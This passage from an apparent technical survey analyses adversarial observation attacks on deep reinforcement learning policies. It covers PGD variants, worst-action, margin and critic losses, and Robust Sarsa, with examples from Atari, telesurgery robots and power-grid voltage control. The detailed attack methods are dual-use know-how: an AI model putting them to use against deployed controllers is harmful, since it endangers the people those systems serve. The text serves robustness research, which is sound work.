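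and steps along sign(m), where μ sets how much of the past to keep. Suppose that two successive gradients, after division by their sum norms, are (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.4, 0.6). Plain PGD would reverse the first input on the second step. With μ = 1 the sum is (0.1, 1.1), so both inputs keep moving the same way. This damps zigzags and can carry the perturbation over a small dip.

Nesterov momentum computes the gradient at the point where the accumulated movement is about to take the perturbation. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) credits Korkmaz with bringing this variant to attacks on policies in 2020. For the loss δ − δ², suppose the attacker is at δ = 0.4 and about to move by 0.2. The slope at 0.4 is +0.2, which would push the attacker further forward, but Nesterov momentum uses the slope at 0.6, which is −0.2, so the attacker starts to slow down before passing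 the peak at 0.5.

Some victims add random noise inside the network or to its input, so the gradient differs each time the attacker computes it. The attacker can compensate by averaging the gradient over several random draws. The random error in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, but the number of gradients to compute grows in proportion to the number of draws, so ten PGD steps with 25 draws each require 250 gradients. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022), injected noise seemed to protect two image classifiers against FGSM and ten-step PGD, but it made them less robust once the attacker averaged the gradients. Averaging is unnecessary when a policy's only randomness is in drawing its action, because the attacker can differentiate the action probabilities directly.

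Langevin dynamics adds noise to the attacker's own search:

δ ← δ + η∇L + √(2ηT) · ξ

η is the step size, ξ is a standard Gaussian vector drawn anew at each step, and the temperature T controls the size of the noise. The attacker then projects δ as usual. Without the projection and for small η, the search would visit each perturbation in proportion to e^(L/T) in the long run, so it favours high losses but can leave a low peak. In the three-action example, the loss must fall to about 1.00 on the way from the corner at (0.25, −0.25) to the better one, even along the path where it falls least. That is 0.20 below the loss at the first corner. At T = 0.1 the search visits this low point about 14% as often as the first corner, and at T = 0.01 practically never. A very high temperature doesn't help either, because the search then wanders almost regardless of the loss.

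### ACADIA

Ali and colleagues combined several of these techniques in three attacks in 2022. Each attack starts with a step of size α in a random direction and then takes 20 steps of 2/255. iACADIA follows the plain gradient, miACADIA adds momentum, and aiACADIA also adapts the step size for each input, as the Adam training algorithm does. aiACADIA divides the running average of an input's gradient by the square root of the running average of the squared gradient. The ratio is close to 1 or −1 if the gradient stays the same and close to 0 if it keeps changing sign.

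These attacks have less varied starting points than PGD, which can start anywhere within the budget. In the three-action example, with α set to a quarter of the budget, iACADIA would not reach C from any of the four possible starting points.

The additions made little difference to untargeted attacks. On the defended Pong agent, PGD, iACADIA and miACADIA all cut the return to −20.9, and aiACADIA cut it to −21. The additions mattered more when the attacker had to induce a particular action, which Ali and colleagues chose at random at every time step. Against the undefended Road Runner agent, PGD and iACADIA succeeded 76% of the time, aiACADIA 97% and miACADIA 98%. miACADIA differs from iACADIA only in using momentum, so momentum accounts for the 22-point gain.

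Computing an untargeted perturbation in Pong took 6 ms with FGSM, 94 with PGD, 82 with iACADIA, 126 with miACADIA and 138 with aiACADIA. The older Carlini and Wagner attack took 716 ms for 1,000 steps. The abstract describes ACADIA as nine times faster than that attack, which is about right for iACADIA, but miACADIA, which Ali and colleagues consider their best variant, is 5.7 times faster.

### The time available

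An attacker has to finish a new perturbation at every time step before a running policy acts, whereas they can spend an hour on a single image for a classifier. Tekgul and Marchal (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, measured the time available. In Pong, which runs at 60 frames per second, about 16 ms per frame remain after the victim's own computation. FGSM took 1.3 ms against a DQN agent and 2.1 ms against a PPO agent.

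They argue that iterative attacks are unrealistic because these attacks are slow and have to query the victim repeatedly and reset the environment. The objection about queries and resets does not apply to a white-box attacker, who can search on a copy of the network. Their timings also allow for several steps. If each gradient step takes about as long as FGSM, an attacker has time for about 12 steps against the DQN and 7 against PPO. In Walker2d, a simulated walking task, the time limit is 7.9 ms and FGSM takes 0.31 ms, which allows about 25 steps.

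These numbers depend on the hardware. Ali and colleagues ran their Pong attacks on a two-core processor without a graphics card. They call any attack that takes under 140 ms realistic, but Pong shows eight frames in that time.

Tekgul and Marchal also point out that FGSM computes a new perturbation for all four frames of an Atari observation at every decision. By then the victim may already have stored the earlier frames, so the attacker would need to change them in the victim's memory. PGD has the same problem. An attacker who can change only the newest frame controls a quarter of the inputs.

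Their solution is a universal perturbation, which the attacker computes in advance and adds to every observation. Adding it takes 0.027 ms. Against the Pong DQN with ε = 0.01, one version took 36 seconds to prepare and lowered the return from 21 to −21, the same drop FGSM caused. Across all their Atari experiments, FGSM was still the most effective attack.

Iterative attacks become much slower with larger networks. In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) attacked surgical robot policies that had learned by imitating a human operator, not from rewards. PGD took 84 to 111 ms per image against the fastest policy and 3.1 to 5.3 seconds against the other two, which generate actions through repeated passes of a large network. A second network, trained to produce perturbations in one pass, took 4 to 20 ms. When the aim was only to disrupt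 the task, both methods cut the success rate to zero. However, the trained network had no fixed perturbation budget, and its training only encouraged changes that resemble natural variations in lighting.

PGD's slowness also made it easier to notice. Nine students watched recordings of attacked robots and pressed a key when something looked wrong. PGD attacks visibly slowed the video, and students reacted to them after 1.8 seconds on average, compared with 5.2 seconds for the trained network and 6.3 seconds for a universal perturbation.

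### Masked gradients

More steps don't help if the gradient is uninformative. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) defines gradient masking as a defence that makes gradients less useful, intentionally or not, but often leaves the model vulnerable to attacks that don't use them. The gradient may be missing or wrong, for example because the victim rounds its inputs. It may also vary at random, or be too small or too large to use.

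Policies for continuous control can produce the last kind without any defence. Many pass their output through tanh, which keeps each action between −1 and 1. At an input of 5, the slope of tanh is only 0.00018. This doesn't affect the sign step, which uses only the sign of each gradient component. But at an input of 10, 32-bit rounding can make the slope exactly zero, as it can for a DQN with very large Q-values. The attacker can avoid this by defining the loss on the values before tanh.

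*Stylized Adversarial Defense* (2020) uses three checks for masked gradients in classifiers: PGD with small steps should beat FGSM, perturbations computed on another network should not beat those computed on the victim, and accuracy should fall to zero for a large enough budget. The LunarLander DQN fails the first check, but the choice of step size could explain that. Comparing the two attacks' final losses would help settle this. The search failed if PGD reached a lower loss than FGSM, but if PGD reached a higher loss and still did less damage, the loss is a poor measure of harm.

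In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026) found what looks like masking in networks trained by reinforcement learning. They tested image classifiers, not control policies. The network's action is to name a class, it receives a reward of 1 if it is right, and there is no next state. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, a 250-step PGD attack left a conventionally trained classifier with 5% accuracy and the reward-trained one with 56%.

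Most of this advantage disappeared under other attacks. Auto-PGD, which adjusts its step size as it runs, left the two classifiers with 15.4% and 16.7% accuracy. The conventional classifier did better than under plain PGD, so the budgets probably differed, and only comparisons within the same attack are reliable. Perturbations computed on the conventional classifier reduced the reward-trained one to 8%, far lower than attacks using its own gradients did, so it fails the second check.

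During the PGD attack, successive gradients of the conventional classifier pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. For the reward-trained classifier, the similarity was about −0.2, so each step tended to undo part of the previous one.

Zou and colleagues attribute the unstable gradients to the randomness of trial-and-error training. Control policies are also trained this way, but a single FGSM step was enough to defeat Huang and colleagues' A3C and TRPO agents, which learned from sampled actions and rewards.

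## Losses that aim at the worst action

More gradient steps help an attacker find higher values of the loss, but any move away from the preferred action raises the untargeted loss. In the three-action example, this loss led FGSM to B, which is 0.2 worse for the victim, although the same budget was enough to reach C, which is 2.0 worse. Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, proposed a loss that targets the most harmful action.

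### The loss and its theorem

Pattanaik and colleagues define the worst action in a state as the one with the lowest Q-value, and an adversarial attack as any perturbation that makes the victim more likely to take that action. They object to Huang and colleagues' loss because lowering the probability of the best action does not necessarily raise the probability of the worst. In the three-action example with ε = 0.25, the untargeted step made both A and C less likely.

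Let a_w be the worst action. The theorem states that the optimal attack minimises the cross-entropy between the victim's policy and a distribution that puts all its probability on a_w:

J(s + δ) = −Σ pᵢ ln π(aᵢ | s + δ), with pᵢ = 1 for a_w and 0 for every other action

The proof is short. Every term except the one for a_w is zero, so J = −ln π(a_w | s + δ). Minimising this is the same as maximising ln π(a_w | s + δ), and because the logarithm always increases, that is the same as maximising π(a_w | s + δ) itself. For a DQN, a softmax over the Q-values again supplies the probabilities. Written as a quantity to maximise, the worst-action loss is

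L(s + δ) = ln π(a_w | s + δ)

The theorem is correct, but it follows mostly from the definition, which already makes a higher probability of a_w the goal. Neither the theorem nor its proof involves the return. The survey *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) repeats that the loss is "guaranteed to maximize the probability" of the worst action. This guarantee applies to the perturbation that minimises J, which a gradient search may not find.

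The new loss also has an advantage that the theorem does not cover. Its gradient is

∇L = Σ pₖ (∇z_w − ∇zₖ), summed over all actions k other than a_w

When the victim is almost certain of its preferred action a*, this gradient is close to ∇z_w − ∇z_{a*}, which does not shrink as the victim's confidence grows, whereas the untargeted gradient does. If the rewards in the three-action example were 1,000 times larger, the untargeted gradient would round to zero, while the worst-action gradient would be (4,000, 6,000). The attacker's code has to compute the logarithm of the softmax in one operation, because computing the probability first would round it to zero, and the logarithm of zero is undefined.

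### Which loss wins at which budget

In the three-action example, C is the worst action and the gradient of the worst-action loss is about (2.88, 6.42). Both components are positive, so a single FGSM step with ε = 0.25 reaches the corner (0.25, 0.25), where the victim takes C and loses 2.0. PGD with the untargeted loss reached that corner only from some random starts.

With ε = 0.1 the order reverses. The worst-action step raises the computed value of C to only 1.0 and its probability from 0.07 to 0.17, so the victim still takes A and loses nothing. The untargeted step (0.1, −0.1) raises the computed value of B to 2.2, so the victim takes B and loses 0.2. The reversal happens because B overtakes A at ε = 0.05, while C overtakes A only at ε = 0.2.

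| Budget | Untargeted loss | Worst-action loss |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | A, loses 0 | A, loses 0 |
| 0.05 to 0.2 | B, loses 0.2 | A, loses 0 |
| Above 0.2 | B, loses 0.2 | C, loses 2.0 |

Against a victim that always takes its top-ranked action, the worst-action loss is better only if the perturbation budget is large enough to make the victim rank the worst action first. With a smaller budget, the attack uses its whole perturbation to promote an action the victim still will not take.

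If the victim samples its actions, however, the worst-action loss is better at every budget in this example, because any rise in the probability of C makes C more frequent. With ε = 0.1, the worst-action step lowers the average true value of the sampled action from 1.78 to 1.59, while the untargeted step raises it slightly, to 1.80. With ε = 0.25, the worst-action step lowers it to 1.00.

An attacker who can predict the victim's choice can compute a perturbation with each of the two losses, run the victim's network on both, and use the one that leads to the action with the lower Q-value in the true state. The attack by Pattanaik and colleagues includes a check of this kind.

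### A search along one gradient

They attacked a double DQN, a DQN variant that uses two copies of the Q-network to avoid overestimating values. The online copy chooses the actions, and the target copy, which lags behind it, supplies value estimates. At each time step, the attack works as follows.

1. Find the victim's preferred action on the clean observation and record its Q-value according to the target copy.
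2. Put the target copy's Q-values through a softmax, compute the gradient of J at the clean observation, and divide it by its Euclidean length.
3. Draw a random distance and move the observation that far against the gradient, so that J falls.
4. Use the online copy to find the action the victim would take on this candidate, and look up that action's Q-value in the true state.
5. If the value is lower than the lowest one so far, keep the candidate.
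6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 a fixed number of times, then show the victim the best candidate.

The printed algorithm takes the budget ε as an input but doesn't use it in step 3. The paper's random-noise attack multiplies each draw by ε, and the gradient version presumably should too. DDPG has no list of actions from which to choose the worst, so the attacker lowers the critic's estimate instead.

This attack computes one gradient per time step, and all its candidates lie on one line, so it is not the multi-step attack that Zhang and colleagues describe. Pattanaik and colleagues also tested a variant with repeated gradient steps, which they call the SGD attack. It takes as many steps as the main attack draws candidates and uses the final point without checking the Q-values. It performed worse than the main attack.

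In the three-action example, suppose the search tries random distances along the worst-action gradient, up to a Euclidean distance of 0.354 (equivalent to ε = 0.25). C overtakes A at 0.281, so about one candidate in five makes the victim take C, and a search with ten candidates succeeds 90% of the time. Going straight to the maximum distance would always work here, but in a real network the loss may fall again further out, and trying random distances guards against that.

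With the equivalent of ε = 0.1, the search finds nothing because C remains too low everywhere on the line and B gets less attractive along it. Random noise of up to 0.1 per input makes the victim take B one time in eight, so an attacker who draws and checks 20 noise samples succeeds 93% of the time. An attacker with no gradient can therefore succeed by checking random samples, provided the observation is small enough for them to cover.

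### Cart-pole and mountain-car

Pattanaik and colleagues compared four attacks on two classic control tasks. In cart-pole, the agent earns 1 for every time step that it keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart. In mountain-car, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, and the agent loses 1 per time step until it reaches the goal or 500 steps have passed. The paper reports the results as curves of normalised reward against attack strength, from which it ranks the attacks:

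| Attack | Loss | Gradients per time step | Checks Q-values? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | Worst-action | 1 | Yes | Strongest |
| Random noise | None | 0 | Yes | Second |
| Repeated gradient steps | Worst-action | Many | No | Weaker than checked noise |
| FGSM, as in Huang and colleagues | Untargeted | 1 | No | Weaker than checked noise |

The paper presents this as evidence for its loss, but both attacks that check the Q-values beat both attacks that do not. An attack that used the worst-action loss and many gradient steps without the check did less damage than random noise with the check. The check therefore seems to account for much of the improvement over FGSM. The comparison does not include a search along the untargeted gradient with the same check, which would have isolated the effect of the loss.

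The tasks also suit random search. Cart-pole observations have four numbers and mountain-car observations have two, so a modest number of random draws covers most directions. Checked noise would probably do much worse on an Atari image, where random changes mostly cancel out, so the ranking is a poor guide to attacks on images.

The same experiment tested a simpler kind of Q-learning that replaces the deep network with a sum of smooth bumps called radial basis functions. These agents withstood the attacks better. Pattanaik and colleagues suggest that the piecewise linear surfaces of deep networks let a small change in the observation cause a bad action.

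### The margin loss

A targeted attack can also work on the network's scores without a softmax. Carlini and Wagner introduced such an attack for image classifiers in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. For a target t, which may be a class or an action, the Euclidean version minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(s + δ), with f = max(z_other − z_t, −κ)

Here z_other is the highest score among the other options. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) calls f a margin loss, because it measures how far the target's score is below z_other. When κ = 0, f reaches zero as soon as the two scores are equal, and perturbing the input further doesn't lower it. A positive κ requires the target's score to exceed z_other by κ, which makes the perturbation less likely to fail when small errors such as rounding alter it.

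The constant c sets how much weight the loss gives to the attack's success relative to the size of the perturbation. If c is too small, the search barely moves from the clean input. If c is too large, the perturbation's size has little effect on how the search reaches the target. The attacker therefore looks for the smallest c for which the attack succeeds. Carlini and Wagner compared losses using 20 values of c per image and 10,000 gradient steps for each value, far more than an attacker could run between two frames of a game.

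In the three-action example with C as the target, f starts at 2.0 because A's score is 2.0 higher than C's. The smallest maximum-norm perturbation that closes this gap is (0.2, 0.2), and its size of 0.2 matches the threshold in the table of budgets above. B does not affect the calculation as long as A scores higher than B. The temperature does not affect it either, and multiplying all rewards by 10 changes only the best value of c. With κ = 0.5, the attacker would need ε = 0.25.

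Carlini and Wagner compared this loss with six others on handwritten digits. When the targets were random wrong digits, cross-entropy always succeeded, with changes about 25% larger than the margin loss needed. Three losses based on differences or thresholds in the softmax probabilities succeeded only about half the time. These results suggest that cross-entropy was not the worst of the seven, although Carlini and Wagner call it that. The low success rate of the three probability-based losses is a reason to attack a policy using scores or log-probabilities rather than raw probabilities.

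To limit the maximum norm, the attack penalises every change above a threshold τ, and lowers τ by 10% whenever all changes are below it. Penalising only the largest change would not push the search to reduce the second largest.

In *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017), Lin, Hong and colleagues applied the Carlini and Wagner attack to DQN and A3C agents in five Atari games. They targeted the action the agent ranked lowest on the clean observation. They limited the perturbation's maximum norm and stopped the search once it fell below 0.007. This threshold is almost two brightness levels of an 8-bit image and seven times the 0.001 that Huang and colleagues often found sufficient.

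For a DQN, the least-preferred action is the one with the lowest Q-value, as in Pattanaik and colleagues' definition. For A3C, it is the action with the lowest probability, which may be no worse than other unlikely actions. Lin and colleagues varied when the attacker strikes and where it tries to lead the victim, but they always used the same method to induce an action, so their results do not show how much targeting the least-preferred action adds.

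Making a network produce one particular output usually takes more than one gradient step. On a classifier with 1,000 classes, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* reports that FGSM reached the least likely class for 0% of images, even when ε could be chosen freely. An iterative version reached it for 98%, and the margin attack for 100%. A policy with six actions is an easier case, but FGSM also did worse than the iterative version on the paper's two ten-class classifiers. It reached a random wrong class for 42% and 51% of images, and the hardest class for 0% and 1%, while the iterative version always succeeded. A comparison of losses that uses only FGSM may therefore make the worst-action loss look weaker than it is.

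### When the lowest Q-value is not the greatest harm

Aiming at the lowest Q-value makes sense only if the Q-values of bad actions are accurate. Pattanaik and colleagues assume that training has brought these values close to optimal. They note that this holds for Q-learning with a table of values as training time goes to infinity, but that nobody has proved it in general for neural networks. The assumption is weakest for bad actions, because a DQN that has learned to play well seldom tries them. Choosing the lowest of several uncertain estimates also favours actions whose values the network underestimates. If the true value of C in the three-action example were 1.9, the worst-action attack with ε = 0.25 would reduce the value of the victim's action by 0.1, half as much as the untargeted attack.

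Some victim networks do not estimate Q-values. Pattanaik and colleagues say their definition covers A3C, but an A3C network usually estimates only V(s), which cannot be used to rank actions. The attacker then has to train a separate critic or target the least likely action instead, as Lin and colleagues did.

Even when the Q-values are accurate, forcing the action with the lowest one may not do the most damage if the attacker can attack again later. Suppose that in state 1 the victim can stop, which ends the episode with a reward of 3, or go on to state 2, where it normally earns 10 but the attacker can make it choose an action worth 0. The Q-values in state 1 are 3 for stopping and 10 for going on, so stopping is the worst action. Forcing it leaves the victim with 3, whereas waiting to attack in state 2 leaves the victim with 0.

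The Q-value of going on is 10 because it is calculated for a victim that acts normally afterwards. In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) point out that "worst action" is therefore ambiguous. The attacker could instead use the Q-values of the worst possible policy, which are 3 for stopping and 0 for going on. But if the budget is too small to fool the victim in state 2, the victim collects 10.

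Sun and colleagues state that, with either definition, a perfectly optimised worst-action attack does not produce the lowest return in some tasks. They show the same for the untargeted loss, using a two-step task much like the one above. Neither loss can therefore establish how badly a policy could do under attack. One response is to have an adversary learn which action to aim at and then use FGSM to steer the victim towards it, as in PA-ATLA, a training method that *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) includes.

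Some attackers want an outcome that the reward does not measure. Gross, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies via Model Checking*, attacked a simulated taxi that never ran out of fuel with a passenger on board. They used a model checker, a program that computes exact probabilities from a complete model of the task, to consider every allowed perturbation in every state the taxi could reach. Changing only the fuel reading, by at most 2 units, made this failure certain. FGSM with the same limit left its probability at zero.

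This outcome requires the taxi to drive well enough to collect the passenger before it fails, and an attack that disrupts every decision can prevent that. Forcing the worst action at every time step would probably have the same drawback. The model checker has an advantage here, but it needs a full model of the task and runs out of memory when there are too many states.

### Voltage control in 2026

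*Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (Chung and Zhang, 2026) used a worst-action target against a double DQN that controls a simulated electricity network with 123 connection points and 20 solar installations. The agent sets the inverters, capacitors, voltage regulators and batteries once an hour. Voltage deviations, power losses and the cost of changing the settings lower its reward.

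The attacker alters only the voltage readings, by at most 0.1. On the scale that the paper uses for voltages, this is 10% of the normal level, twice the deviation that counts as a violation. The target is the action with the lowest Q-value. FGSM takes one step of 0.1, while PGD starts at a random point and takes 20 steps of 0.0125. Over 50 episodes of 24 hours each, the results were:

| | No attack | FGSM | PGD |
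|---|---|---|---|
| Average return | −7.11 | −23.34 | −19.96 |
| Average drop in the Q-value of the action | – | 0.93 | 1.88 |
| Voltage violations | 650 | 3,000 | 5,437 |

PGD lowered the Q-value of the victim's actions, the measure closest to what it optimises, twice as much as FGSM. It also caused 81% more voltage violations, yet it reduced the return less. Inaccurate Q-values or effects that build up over the day could explain this. Chung and Zhang attribute the extra violations to PGD's closer fit to the agent's value function, but that does not explain the smaller drop in return. A breakdown of the reward might, since FGSM may have caused more switching, larger power losses or fewer but more severe voltage deviations.

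The paper describes J as the discrepancy between the victim's policy and a policy built around the worst action, and its formulas add the sign of the gradient of J. As printed, the formulas would push the victim away from the worst action. The large drops in Q-value suggest that the code pushes the victim toward the worst action, as intended, and that the printed sign is an error.

Chung and Zhang also trained an agent under each attack. The agent trained on FGSM had no voltage violations under FGSM, but 257 under PGD, with a return of −10.35. The agent trained on PGD had none under either attack, with returns of −9.16 under FGSM and −8.49 under PGD. Without an attack, both agents also did slightly better than the original agent. All these tests used the same worst-action target as the training, so the agents may be less robust to an attacker who uses a different loss.

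## Losses that use a value estimate

An attacker cannot list every action of a robot that sets six joint torques and pick the worst, and a search might find torques that the victim would not produce for any observation within the budget. The attacker therefore perturbs the observation to lower a critic's estimate of the value of the action the victim takes. Pattanaik and colleagues proposed this attack for DDPG, but their published gradient contains an error, which Zhang and colleagues corrected three years later.

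### The true state and the perturbed one

Write s for the true state and ŝ = s + δ for what the victim sees. The victim chooses π(ŝ) but carries it out in s, so the value of its action is Q(s, π(ŝ)). As a quantity to maximise, the critic loss is

L(s + δ) = −Q(s, π(s + δ))

Pattanaik and colleagues lower Q by following a different gradient:

∇Q = ∂Q/∂s + ∂Q/∂a · ∂π/∂s

This is the gradient of Q(ŝ, π(ŝ)), the value the action would have if the perturbed observation were true. Its first term measures how the value would change if the state itself changed, but an observation attack cannot change the state, so the correct gradient is only the second term. Correcting this takes a small code change that gives the policy the perturbed observation and the critic the clean one.

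The rest of the DDPG attack uses the same search along one gradient that Pattanaik and colleagues used on the double DQN. Its final check uses the right quantity, Q(s, π(ŝ)), so the attack never accepts a perturbation that helps the victim by the critic's estimate. But all the candidates it checks lie along the wrong gradient.

Their experiments were unlikely to expose the error. They compared attacks only on cart-pole and mountain-car, where the actions are discrete. They used the DDPG version to retrain two simulated robots, Hopper and Half Cheetah, but then tested them under changed physical parameters, not under attack. Zhang and colleagues write that the corrected form is "more successful" but give no figures for the difference.

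### The error in a small example

Suppose that the state, the observation and the action are single numbers, and that

π(s) = max(s, 0) and Q(s, a) = 5s − (a − max(s, 0))²

Higher states are better, and the victim always takes the best action, max(s, 0). The true state is 0 and the budget is ε = 0.5.

The uncorrected attack minimises Q(ŝ, π(ŝ)). The squared term is always zero here because π(ŝ) is the best action for ŝ, which leaves 5ŝ. The minimum is at ŝ = −0.5, where the apparent value is −2.5. The victim sees −0.5 and takes action 0, which is the right action in the true state, so it loses nothing.

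The corrected attack minimises Q(0, π(ŝ)) = −max(ŝ, 0)². The minimum is at ŝ = +0.5, where the victim takes action 0.5 and loses 0.25. The uncorrected attack avoids this observation because it looks like a good state.

Checking Q(s, π(ŝ)) does not help the search, because every candidate below zero leads to the same action. With ten random draws between −0.5 and 0.5 and the same check, the victim would lose about 0.17 on average. The gradient-free attack of Pattanaik and colleagues therefore beats their gradient attack in this example.

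The critic loss also works for a policy that samples from a list of actions. The attacker then lowers the average of Q(s, a), weighted by the probabilities π(a | ŝ). In the earlier example with actions A, B and C, the gradient of this loss is about (0.47, 0.76). With ε = 0.25, FGSM moves to (0.25, 0.25), the corner that makes C most likely. The untargeted loss pointed towards B because it does not include Q-values. In the critic loss, C's low value outweighs its low probability.

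### When the first gradient is zero

The corrected loss has a difficulty of its own. At the clean observation its gradient is

∇L = −∂Q/∂a · ∂π/∂s, with ∂Q/∂a taken at the victim's own action π(s)

If that action maximises the critic's estimate and lies inside the allowed range, ∂Q/∂a is zero, so the whole gradient is zero however sensitive the policy is to its input. In the example, the slope of −(a − 0)² at a = 0 is zero. FGSM uses the sign of the gradient, which is also zero, so it leaves the input unchanged.

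DDPG training tends to produce this situation because it adjusts the policy's weights to increase the critic's value estimate until ∂Q/∂a is close to zero. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* that the critic attack uses the same chain of gradients as DDPG training but changes the observation instead of the weights. The better the training has worked, the smaller the gradient is at the first attack step.

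At this point, the uncorrected gradient reduces to ∂Q/∂s, the term that should not be there, instead of vanishing. If a search computes only one gradient, at the clean observation, this error can therefore determine its entire direction.

In practice, training does not reach an exact maximum, so a small gradient remains. FGSM takes a full step however small the gradient is, so a small critic error can determine the attack's direction. Suppose the true state is 0.1 and the victim correctly takes action 0.1, but the critic places the best action at 0.11. The critic assigns lower values to actions below 0.1, so FGSM moves the observation down to −0.4. The victim then takes action 0 and loses 0.01. A step in the other direction would have led to action 0.6 and a loss of 0.25. PGD from the clean observation moves in the same wrong direction and stops when it reaches the flat part of the policy.

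A random start or Langevin noise moves the search off the flat point, but this may not be enough. When the true state is 0, half of random starts land below zero, where the policy is flat, so the gradient stays zero.

Some actions sit at a limit, such as full torque. The critic's slope may not be zero there, since the best action might lie beyond the limit. But if the policy reaches the limit through tanh, its own slope is almost zero, so the product is again close to zero.

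### Why a low state value is the wrong target

PPO trains a critic for V(s), not Q(s, a). An attacker who has only this critic might look for an observation with a low V(ŝ). For a deterministic policy, V(ŝ) equals Q(ŝ, π(ŝ)), so this loss is the same as the uncorrected one. In the example, V(ŝ) is 5ŝ, so the attacker again picks −0.5 and achieves nothing.

The attack changes the observation so that the victim's value estimate, V(ŝ), is low. For example, the changed observation may show a car an obstacle close ahead, which makes the car brake. Whether braking does harm depends on the real road, and V(ŝ) doesn't measure that because it is computed from the changed observation.

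Zhang and colleagues explain this mismatch and still use the V(ŝ) attack as their critic baseline for PPO, since PPO provides no Q-values. The average returns of their ordinary agents in three simulated walking and hopping tasks were:

| Task | Budget | No attack | Random noise | Lowest V(ŝ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,168 | 2,915 | 1,799 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,620 | 4,480 | 4,589 |
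| Humanoid | 0.075 | 5,271 | 5,648 | 5,495 |

In Walker2d and Humanoid, the attack did no more damage than random noise. It did more damage in Hopper, but an attack with the wrong objective can do this by accident, because an observation that resembles a much worse state may also lead the policy to take a very different action.

Zhang and colleagues also used the V(ŝ) attack for adversarial training, perturbing half or all of the training steps, and the resulting PPO agents hardly learned to move. The Hopper agent trained with half its steps under attack had a return of 174 when no attack was applied. These results show that training on this particular loss fails, though Zhang and colleagues present them as a failure of naive adversarial training. They leave open how PPO would do if it trained against the corrected loss.

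An attacker can use a state value V if it can predict the state that the victim's action leads to. The attacker feeds the true state and the action π(ŝ) into a model of the task, obtains the next state s′, and lowers the reward plus γV(s′). Fan and colleagues attacked safe controllers this way, with a learned score for constraint violations in place of V. Their objective is ĉ(f(o, π(o + δ))), where π is a substitute for the victim's policy, f is a model fitted to recorded transitions that predicts the next observation, and ĉ scores that observation. The perturbation enters only through the policy, as in the corrected critic loss, and the attacker needs no Q-values.

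### Robust Sarsa

Zhang and colleagues see a more general weakness in attacks that use the critic from training. If the critic is inaccurate or its gradients are uninformative, the attack fails, and the victim looks robust only because the critic is poor. Their Robust Sarsa attack trains a new critic for the finished policy.

The name comes from Sarsa, an algorithm that learns from sequences of state, action, reward, next state and next action. The attack has three stages.

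1. Run the frozen victim without perturbations and record these sequences.
2. Train a network Q to predict the victim's future reward, with a penalty if its estimate changes sharply when the action changes slightly.
3. Use this network in the corrected critic loss and search for a perturbation with PGD.

The training loss for the new critic is

Σ [r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]² + λ Σ max [Q(s, â) − Q(s, a)]²

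where the maximum runs over all actions â close to a, for example within 0.05 when actions range from 0 to 1. The first sum makes the estimates consistent over time: the value now should equal the reward plus the discounted value of what the victim does next. The second is the robustness penalty, and λ sets its weight.

For example, if γ = 0.9, the reward is 1, and the value estimates are 9 for the current step and 10 for the next, the temporal-difference error is 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 1. If a nearby action has an estimate of 7, the penalty term is (7 − 9)² = 4. With λ = 0.1, this record adds 1 + 0.4 = 1.4 to the loss.

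The penalty addresses a gap in the data. A frozen DDPG victim takes exactly one action in each state, so its records determine the value estimate for that action but not for nearby actions. A network can fit the records perfectly and still have a steep, meaningless slope with respect to the action, and the attack follows this slope. Suppose that in the earlier example, with the true state at 0, the critic wrongly gives action 0.05 a value of −1. An attacker who trusts this estimate shows the victim 0.05, and the victim loses only 0.0025, a hundredth of what it would have lost under the best perturbation. The penalty discourages such dips by raising the training loss when they occur.

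However, the penalty cannot give the critic a correct slope where the data contain no information about it. On its own, the penalty favours a critic that is flat around every recorded action. The critic has to learn the slope from the randomness in a PPO victim's actions, or from similar states in which the victim acted differently.

Finding the exact maximum in the penalty would be slow, so Zhang and colleagues replace it with an upper bound. They compute the bound with convex relaxation, which encloses the network's possible outputs in a simpler region. During training, they gradually widen the range of nearby actions from zero. They also train critics with several values of λ and keep the critic whose attack lowers the victim's return most.

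To test the penalty, they repeated the attack with critics trained without it. The table gives the victim's average return over 50 episodes, so a lower return means a stronger attack. The "regularised" victims were trained with an extra term that limits how far the policy's output can change within the budget.

| Task | Ordinary victim, no penalty | Ordinary victim, with penalty | Regularised victim, no penalty | Regularised victim, with penalty |
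|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, PPO | 2,757 | 779 | 3,015 | 1,236 |
| Walker2d, PPO | 2,225 | 914 | 3,701 | 2,168 |
| Humanoid, PPO | 716 | 1,036 | 6,241 | 4,707 |
| Ant, DDPG | 700 | 336 | 2,380 | 1,820 |
| Hopper, DDPG | 1,362 | 606 | 1,323 | 1,258 |
| Inverted pendulum, DDPG | 1,000 | 92 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reacher, DDPG | −24.1 | −21.7 | −11.7 | −11.4 |
| Walker2d, DDPG | 951 | 959 | 3,200 | 1,986 |

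The penalty strengthened the attack in 11 of the 16 comparisons. The effect was clearest for the ordinary pendulum agent, which kept its perfect score of 1,000 under the attack without the penalty but scored 92 when the penalty was added. Testing with only the first attack would have made the agent look robust.

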